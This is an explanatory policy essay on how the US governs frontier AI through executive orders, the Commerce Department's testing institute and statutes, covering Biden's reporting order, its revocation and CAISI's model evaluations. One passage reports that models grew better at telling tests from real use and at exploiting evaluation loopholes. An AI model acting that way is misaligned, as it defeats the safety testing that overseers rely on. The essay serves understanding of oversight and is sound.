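# Executive Orders, Government AI Institutes and Legislation in the Making of Frontier AI Rules

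## What an executive order, a government institute and a statute can each do

Governments can make rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in several ways. A legislature can pass a statute, which binds companies and citizens until it expires, the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. A US president can sign an executive order, a written direction to federal agencies. A ministry can set up a government AI institute, a public body that tests advanced models and develops methods and standards but usually cannot compel anyone to act. From 2023 on, the United States and Britain relied mainly on orders, institutes and older statutes to govern the most capable models. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey guided by more than 100 experts, found that most risk management was still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions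 had begun to turn some practices into legal duties.

The legal limits differ by country. US limits matter most in practice because the companies with a clear lead (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) are subject to them.

### Frontier models and testing before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Sixteen companies adopted nearly this wording in a pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, archived in full by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The models that meet this definition change as the field advances. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples from March 2025, and newer models have since overtaken both. A legal rule therefore needs a measurable criterion, such as the amount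 of computation used in training. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to plan for replacing the metric as well as updating its threshold.

Pre-deployment testing means that someone outside the developer evaluates a model before its general release. Governments want this partly because some releases are irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work, anyone can copy them. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also report that such testing had become harder to do reliably than a year earlier, since models had become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations. A clean result is therefore weak evidence of safety.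 Early access more dependably gives a government some weeks to find threats and prepare a response.

### Where an executive order gets its force

The US Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but the power is widely accepted. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a guide for members of Congress, traces the practice to George Washington, who asked his department heads for a "clear account" of their affairs. An order has legal effect only if it draws on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. Without either, a president can still tell agencies to study a subject or to use powers they already hold, but cannot create a duty for a private company.

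The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them because no statute authorised the seizure and Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a remedy for labour disputes five years earlier. Courts now rely less on the majority opinion than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by whether Congress had authorised them, been silent or opposed them. A president who acts with Congress's authorisation, express or implied, is at his strongest because he has his own powers plus all that Congress can delegate. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the outcome depends heavily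 on events. A president who acts against Congress's will is at his "lowest ebb" and can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives to him alone.

The Court has since described the scheme as a spectrum with intermediate points. Congress's silence can strengthen a president's position over time. In a 1915 case, the Court upheld an order reserving public land, though no statute allowed it, because Congress had acquiesced in at least 252 similar orders. Frontier AI has no such history, so a president who tried to require a licence for every new model would start in the twilight zone at best, and would drop to the weakest position if Congress passed a law making testing voluntary. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), a legal critique of the second Trump administration, predicts that courts would immediately block a permitting scheme that lacked even an arguable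 basis in statute.

### Delegated authority and its limits

Most domestic orders that apply to private parties rely on delegated authority, which is power that a statute has already given the executive and that officials can apply to a new subject without a new law. Sources of this authority include export control law and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on supplies for national defence. The scope of a delegation depends on its wording. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld limits on entry from certain countries because immigration law lets the president suspend the entry of "any class of aliens" for as long as he thinks necessary. The Court found that every clause of that provision showed deference to the president.

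The U.S. Supreme Court read another old statute much more narrowly in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency, and President Trump had used it in 2025 to impose tariffs on most of the world. Six justices held that the power to regulate does not include the power to tax. Chief Justice Roberts also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic or political significance. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) explains, so it is not binding precedent. The doctrine itself rests on earlier cases, chiefly *West Virginia v. EPA*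 (2022). Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts also no longer defer to an agency's own reading of the statute it administers.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies these cases to AI in the most detail. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the authority to restrict the release of frontier models in general, and that Congress would have to grant it explicitly. Their conclusion is more persuasive because both want the government to have that power and to act quickly. But they are predicting how courts would finally rule, and a doubtful reading of an old statute can govern an industry for a year before that happens. Trump announced the first of his emergency tariffs on February 1, 2025. Lower courts ruled against them but let them stay in force during the appeals, and the Supreme Court decided the case on February 20, 2026.

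Even an agency with authority must follow the procedure for rulemaking, which turns a statute's general terms into detailed, binding rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers them and then publishes a final rule. A court can throw the rule out as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important side of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its evidence. According to Mark and Scher, a significant rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for comment, and up to 90 more days in review. The total can reach 240 days, not counting drafting or replies to comments, and the comment period alone can last 180 days for complex rules. By comparison, over roughly the year before February 2026, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably finish grew from ones that take a programmer under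 10 minutes to ones that take about half an hour.

An agency can sometimes avoid the wait. The Act exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, and it lets an agency skip comments for "good cause", which usually means an emergency. Courts generally read that exception narrowly, but they accepted it for a 2003 rule on revoking pilots' licences that responded to the attacks of September 2001. Congress can also waive the required steps when it passes the statute that gives an agency its power to make rules.

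The Act does not cover the president personally, so people who object to an order usually sue the officials who carry it out. To sue, they must show that the order harms them.

Free speech law is another constraint. Courts presume that a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, is unconstitutional. That presumption applies here only if a model or its output counts as speech, and the Supreme Court has not decided either question. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects AI outputs because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and because a developer's choices about training data and guardrails resemble an editor's. Mark and Scher are more cautious. They expect protection for the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and for text that people produce with a model, but not for the weights, because weights instruct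 a machine and do not communicate anything between people.

If the First Amendment does apply, the government can defend a licensing requirement more easily than an outright ban on publication. To ban publication, it must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, the test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. A court accepted such a showing in 1979 for a magazine article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. A licensing requirement can survive if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can go to court and the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. A legislature can write those safeguards into a statute, whereas informal pressure on a company to delay a release includes none of them.

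### What an institute can do without powers

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes these two institutes and Japan's as technical government bodies with a mandate on advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their core work is research, standards and cooperation, centred on safety evaluations. An institute can test models that developers hand over, publish methods and findings, and sign agreements with companies and with its counterparts abroad, but it cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone.

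Companies have cooperated anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the US institute models for testing before release since 2024, according to a May 2026 commentary by the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Labs do the same in Britain because they find the reviews useful, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. The weakness of this arrangement is that developers decide for themselves whether the reviews are useful, and they can change their minds when a test threatens a launch date.

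An institute can also influence rules more slowly, by helping to write standards. Its staff know the technology and speak for a government, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) calls this combination their main asset in standards bodies. A standard is not binding at first, but it can become so if a purchasing officer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it in a statute. Private auditors are a possible alternative to institutes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving them deep access to companies' confidential information, partly so that the public need not depend entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility.

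### The instruments ranked by binding force

The table runs from the weakest instrument to the strongest. An institute's testing agreement normally belongs in the top row.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Cost of a breach | Who can undo it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Nobody in law; the signatory's reputation is at stake | Criticism | The company, in a day |
| Procurement terms | Companies that sell to the government | Loss of the contract | The president or agency, in a day for future contracts; a court, in months |
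| Order resting on an old statute | Officials, and private parties as far as the statute reaches | The old statute's penalties | The president or a successor, in a day; a court, in months or years; Congress, by statute |
| Agency rule | Everyone the rule covers | Penalties that the parent statute sets | The agency, through new rulemaking, in most of a year; a court; Congress |
| New statute | Everyone it covers, and the executive too | Penalties that the legislature chooses | The legislature, often in years; a court, on constitutional grounds |

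A voluntary pledge can be more ambitious than a binding law. In the Seoul pledge, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set in advance, which is more than most statutes require. But the pledge sets no penalty, and it lets signatories change their approach if they publicly explain why. Such promises do have some effect. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

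Procurement terms can affect products sold outside government, because a company that wants federal business may change its product for every customer. But courts can strike such terms down, as a federal appeals court did in 1996 with an executive order that barred the government from contracting with employers who permanently replaced striking workers.

An order stays in force when its author leaves office, but a successor can revoke it with a signature. Richards gives the example of an April 1992 order in which George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to post a notice telling workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in January 2009. Congress can also cancel an order that rests on delegated power, but it needs a new statute to do so, and the president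 can veto the bill.

US states also pass statutes, which bind companies within the state even if the president opposes them. Congress can preempt, or displace, state law by passing a federal statute, and an agency can do so when acting within power that Congress has given it. An executive order alone cannot preempt state law, and Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws accordingly directed White House advisers to work with Congress on a federal statute that would preempt them (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), thought it certain that states would challenge any concrete step the administration took on its own.

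### Acting before legislating

The simplest argument for starting with the executive is speed. A president can sign an order in a day, and an institute can begin testing as soon as a developer agrees. The James Madison Institute's commentary points out that a proposal for labs to share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release would need no new legislation and no novel legal authority. Expertise is another reason to start there. Few legislators can judge whether a model would help someone attack a power grid, but an institute can hire people to test it.

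One argument for executive orders is that a president can amend them quickly as the government learns what works. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. An order that is easy to amend makes early mistakes easier to correct. Bommasani and colleagues recommend policy that generates evidence, and testing and reporting do so even when the first thresholds turn out to be wrong. The argument is much stronger for gathering information than for blocking releases, because mistakenly blocking a release immediately harms the developer and its customers.

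One objection is that this impermanence gives companies little reason to build expensive compliance systems for a duty that may end when the next president takes office. Critics worry more about officials' discretion. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress (2026), imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other. The James Madison Institute, from the opposite side of politics, warns that a regulatory choke point built with good intentions will become a political tool for whoever inherits it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, on the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, objects that officials had no agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous and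 acted only after the model's release.

Accountability is the hardest of these problems to fix from outside. When a company agrees to a government request, there may be no binding decision for a court to review, and the public gets no chance to comment. Just Security argues that the largest developers may prefer this arrangement, since firms with good access to the White House can gain more from influencing how it uses its discretion than from a comprehensive statute. This claim can be tested against what the companies ask Congress for. Courts cannot solve the problem alone. Bloomberg Government's *Tariff Decision Does Little to Check Trump's Unilateral Actions* (2026) points out that stopping a few high-profile actions does not restore Congress's day-to-day influence over administration.

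The effect of executive action depends heavily on whether it leads to legislation or takes its place. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early governance choices can constrain later ones, so a stopgap may last longer than intended. Congress can also adopt an order after it is issued. In 1923 President Harding issued an order creating a petroleum reserve in Alaska that included submerged land, though it was unclear whether any statute let him include it. The Supreme Court held in 1997 that Congress had settled the matter when it recognised the reserve in the law that made Alaska a state. The equivalent for AI would be a legislature adopting into law a reporting duty or a testing body that the executive had set up.

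## The 2023 Biden order and its reporting duties

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It was the first US attempt to place duties on frontier developers without a new law, and it lasted just under fifteen months. Most of the order directed federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also applied to private companies, chiefly through the Defense Production Act.

### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

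The order followed eight voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made to the White House on July 21, 2023. The administration said the same day that it was drafting an executive order, according to the announcement preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of the companies' commitments. The companies promised to test new models by red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and to look especially at weapons, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself. They also agreed to share information about risks with each other and with governments, to limit access to model weights to staff who needed it, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments covered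 marking AI-generated images and audio, publishing a report on each significant new model, studying social harms, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. Eight more companies signed in September, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the test to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called the commitments only a first step towards binding obligations.

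*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence. A company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private, so the scores measure disclosure better than conduct. Outsiders have little other evidence, because nobody created a mechanism to monitor the commitments.

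### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The text in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, lists three subjects for those reports:

- training runs under way or planned, and how the company protected them against sophisticated attackers;
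- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on four dangers: help for non-state groups seeking biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

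Unlike the July commitments, these duties had legal force. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the Act provides criminal penalties for noncompliance. The government would also learn of a training run before it began. In other respects the order required less. Section 4.2 set no safety standard for models and gave Commerce no power to delay a release. The reports were also confidential, whereas in July the companies had promised to publish theirs.

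The legal basis was Title VII of the Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This power expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. Biden did not use Title I, the much stronger part of the Act, which lets a president give government orders priority and require companies to accept contracts.

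Section 4.2 also set out duties for cloud companies, based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law at issue in the later tariff case. Biden notified Congress of this the same day in a letter printed as the White House's *House Document 118-75* (2023). He told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to check their customers' identities.

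### The thresholds, with a worked example

AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) reproduces the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which was based partly on what the model could do. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (weights), work across many contexts, and perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example was making it substantially easier for non-experts to make chemical or biological weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

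The order also set numerical tests, which applied until Commerce wrote its own:

| What | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing cluster | Machines in one data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |

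An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication. A common approximation for language models multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (fragments of text) and then by six. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens:

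6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26

This model is just over the reporting threshold. If it were trained on 16 trillion tokens, the total would fall to 9.6 × 10^25 operations, and the developer would have nothing to report. The total also depends on how operations are counted. Commerce later proposed to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, in line with industry practice. Counting the pair as one would have put the same model at about half the threshold.

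The limit for biological models was a thousand times lower. A model with 10 billion parameters crosses it after about 1.7 trillion tokens.

The cluster threshold is consistent with the first threshold, of 10^26 operations. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform that many. Real training runs fall well short of a cluster's theoretical maximum speed, and at 40% of it the run would take about a month. The cluster rule therefore let the government identify who could train a reportable model within weeks, even if they had announced no plan to do so.

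In September 2024 Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded these thresholds, and said that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the 10^26 figure. Like the July commitments, the reporting duty was aimed at the next generation of models.

### What agencies completed and what they left as drafts

On January 26, 2024, two days before its deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that the government had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" developers to report. By then, Commerce had also proposed the rule on cloud companies, and nine agencies had assessed the risks of AI in critical infrastructure such as the electric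 grid.

The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had finished every action due by the order's first anniversary, more than a hundred in all. Companies had told Commerce about their red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters. The new testing institute at Commerce had signed agreements with two developers. The government had hired over 250 AI specialists and set rules for its own use and purchase of AI. It had also written a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which federally funded scientists would have to follow from 2025. This was the administration's own tally, and it counted completed tasks without measuring whether they made anyone safer. The public could not judge the most important item, the companies' reports, because the Act forbids publishing them unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defence.

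The survey was done only once, but the order called for reports "on an ongoing basis", so Commerce proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024. A company would notify the department every quarter if it had conducted a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. Commerce would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If the company later had nothing to report, it would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

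The proposal also raised the network speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines sit in one data centre. It left biological models to a separate survey. It added a fourth subject to the order's three, covering any other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. Commerce estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which is about 330 hours for each of 15 companies, or two months of one employee's time.

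Comments closed on October 11, 2024, which left Commerce 101 days to answer them and issue a final rule before Biden's term ended. It missed that deadline, mainly because it had taken more than ten months to publish the reporting proposal. It did not finalise the cloud rule either.

### Whether the Act was stretched beyond its purpose

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, makes the fullest case against the order. Mehra argues that the Defense Production Act exists to secure the goods the country's defence requires. Presidents have used it to expand mining, speed up the trans-Alaska oil pipeline and obtain ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, but AI was not in short supply, and the order sought information about models rather than goods. Mehra concedes that the Act gives presidents broad power to gather information, but argues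 that they can use it only for the "enforcement or administration" of the Act itself, not to collect material for future regulation.

Mehra also cites the 1996 ruling on striker replacements, *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, which required a clear link between an executive order and the purposes of the statute behind it. Mehra thinks courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, because compliance and product delays could be costly.

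Commerce replied in the proposed rule that the defence industry would need the most capable AI models to stay competitive, since makers of military aircraft, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI. To plan for that, officials needed to know which companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable enough for uses where a failure could kill someone, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. They also had to prepare for adversaries using the models to develop weapons. Commerce has long used the same section of the Act to survey other industries. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024), a paper by independent lawyers, also named the statute among the most promising existing powers for overseeing frontier models.

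The reply is persuasive for most of what section 4.2 required. Congress expressly authorised studies of industrial capability, and a survey of who is training large models and how well they guard them is such a study. Section 4.2 names biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication. Mehra's claim that the order pursued "generic societal harms" relies instead on quotations from the order's opening statement of purpose and principles, which mentions discrimination and disinformation. The major questions argument is also weak, because the duty fell on at most 15 rich companies and took each of them a few hundred hours a year.

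The objection is stronger against the scheme's permanence, because an open-ended quarterly duty with a catch-all category looks more like supervising an industry than studying it. Mehra accepts that a narrower order, tied to specific foreign threats and concrete defence needs, would probably survive in court. No court ruled on the question before the order ended.

### How industry groups and Congress reacted

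Industry opinion was divided. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, approved of the order. Its July 2024 *Recap on Implementation of the AI Executive Order at 270 Days* described the order as a comprehensive strategy and traced it partly to the voluntary commitments. Large developers had already promised much of what the order required them to report, which made the order easier to accept.

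Groups that favour small government opposed the order. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called the link between AI and national defence extremely limited and warned that the order would make the executive a "gatekeeper". To argue that dangerous models were far off, the group cited an unclaimed $5 million prize for an AI that could perform like a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so that part of its argument no longer holds.

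Rozenshtein recalls that Republicans in Congress called the reporting requirements "overreach". At a House Oversight hearing in March 2024, which The Washington Times (2024) covered, the witness Neil Chilson counted 136 requirements in the order and said that no president had issued such a long and detailed order on a policy issue. He accepted that some of the planned work was appropriate, but argued that the president had no authority to impose the order's obligations on private companies. He also argued that the government would be monitoring an entire industry for risks unrelated to production.

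Congress neither wrote the reporting duty into law nor cancelled it. Mehra counts more than 120 AI bills before Congress by January 2025, but only a handful passed, mostly as parts of larger laws that promoted research. The duty therefore depended on who was president, and Donald Trump had campaigned on a promise to repeal the order.

### The revocation and Executive Order 14179

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. Legal notes reproduced by CustomsMobile show that he did so through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden-era measures. He had described the duty to share test results as one of his predecessor's most "radical practices", according to Loesel's (2026) James Madison Institute commentary, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*.

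Revoking an order does not by itself undo what agencies have done under it. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required his advisers to review immediately all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under Biden's order, and to write a new action plan for AI (Federal Register, 2025). The legal form of each measure determined what happened to it.

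| Measure | After January 20, 2025 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction to require reports from developers | Ended at once | It existed only in the order |
| Proposed rules on quarterly reports and cloud customers | Remained drafts | Commerce had not issued final rules |
| Rules for the government's own use and purchase of AI | Stayed until the White House budget office replaced them in April 2025 | The office had issued them as separate memoranda |
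| Health department rule on transparency for AI in certified medical software | Stayed in force | It was a final rule, which an agency can repeal only through new rulemaking |
| The institute's testing of new models | Continued | It rested on agreements with the companies |
| The July 2023 voluntary commitments | Stayed in place | The companies had made them, and the order was not their source |
| The Defense Production Act's power to gather information | Stayed in force | It comes from a statute |

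The last row matters most for later events. A 2012 executive order had delegated the Act's information-gathering power to Commerce, which cited that order alongside Biden's as authority for its proposed rule. Revoking Biden's order removed the president's instruction to use the power but not the power itself, so Commerce could still legally have sent developers another survey in February 2025.

About a year later, in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein believes Hegseth had Title I in mind, a far more coercive power than the one Republicans objected to under Biden. He adds that Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all, though it did not settle which demands the Act allows.

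In May 2026 the administration was considering a review of models before release. Loesel thought the plan was similar to the policy the administration had scrapped and "arguably more intrusive". An analysis in Lawfare that month listed the Defense Production Act among a few statutes that might support mandatory vetting. The order Trump signed in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework instead.

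## The US testing institute at the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department's testing institute outlasted the executive order that prompted its creation. It opened as the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. No statute created it or has since given it powers, so it can publish its results only as long as the administration allows.

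### Why the institute sits in a measurement agency

The Biden administration announced the institute on November 1, 2023, at an AI summit in Britain, two days after the president signed his order. It placed the institute inside NIST, which develops measurements and standards and is not a regulator. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the department would build on NIST's long history of developing standards. The administration also used an existing agency so that the institute could start work without waiting for Congress on the tasks Biden's order had given Commerce, including guidance on red-teaming.

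Placing the institute in NIST probably made companies more willing to cooperate, because NIST is a measurement agency and cannot fine a developer that shares an unreleased model with it. But NIST belongs to a department whose main mission is economic growth, which can conflict with safety. For that reason, some members of Congress have considered moving the institute to the department responsible for energy, defence or foreign affairs, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

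Beyond testing, Commerce initially wanted the institute to develop standards for the safety and security of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide test environments where researchers could study both new risks and known harms. Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly as the first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). The institute also brought companies, universities and civil society groups into a consortium to develop evaluation methods. A year after Biden's order, the consortium had about 280 members, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

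### Three names and what changed with them

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first renaming on June 3, 2025. The title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The renaming changed the institute's list of tasks but removed no legal constraint, because the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

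| Task | AISI, November 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Safety, security and testing of models | Security guidance and voluntary industry standards | Same as 2025 |
| Evaluations | The most advanced models, with test environments for outside researchers | Risks to national security, especially cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Same as 2025 |
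| Agreements with developers | None yet | Voluntary agreements | Same as 2025 |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Adversaries' models | Not on the list | Tests for security flaws and foreign influence | Same as 2025 |
| Work abroad | Alignment with allied institutes | Opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation of US technology | Same as 2025 |

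The institute's duties have included testing advanced models and helping to write standards under all three of its names. An instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), narrowed the testing. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* identified the work against foreign regulation as new.

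The autumn 2026 renaming changed little except the vocabulary. It followed an executive order that directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported in September. The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats much of the 2025 wording with "SI" in place of "AI".

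Observers disagreed about how much the 2025 change mattered. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the institute's main role as "more or less the same". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for an advocacy group, MacKenzie took the survival of the core mission as a sign of support from both parties. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

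Later events support MacKenzie on testing, which the Trump administration expanded. Carvao is right about the rest of the mission, because the work on synthetic content disappeared and the institute's main task abroad changed from aligning with allies to resisting their rules.

### What the testing agreements give the government

The institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on August 29, 2024. Each company agreed to give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

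The Trump administration kept both agreements but renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's instructions and its July 2025 AI Action Plan. In May 2026 a spokesperson described them as "ongoing" under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. On May 5, CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, for a total of five.

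NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to help, and a criminal may later find a way around the refusals. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, and specialists from other agencies can take part through a task force that CAISI convenes. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased.

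The company keeps the most commercially important decisions, which are when to release a model and whether to act on what the testers find. NIST's announcement mentions only "voluntary product improvements". The 2024 agreements cover "major new models", a phrase that, unlike Biden's order, sets no numerical threshold, so what a company must share is open to dispute.

Either side can also leave the agreements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as not legally binding, and NIST's two announcements mention no notice period or penalty for leaving. The administration changed the terms of the 2024 agreements without a vote in Congress. Later in May 2026, according to Transformer, Commerce removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation.

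### What the published tests measured

CAISI had access to American models and downloaded Chinese ones, so it could run the same tests on both. Between September 2025 and July 2026, it published assessments that compared models from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, with American models.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 shows the method most clearly. CAISI (2026) ran the model on nine benchmarks in five fields. It committed itself to the set of benchmarks in advance, so that it could not pick the ones that favoured American models. To combine the scores, it borrowed item response theory from the design of school exams, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

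p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by about ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

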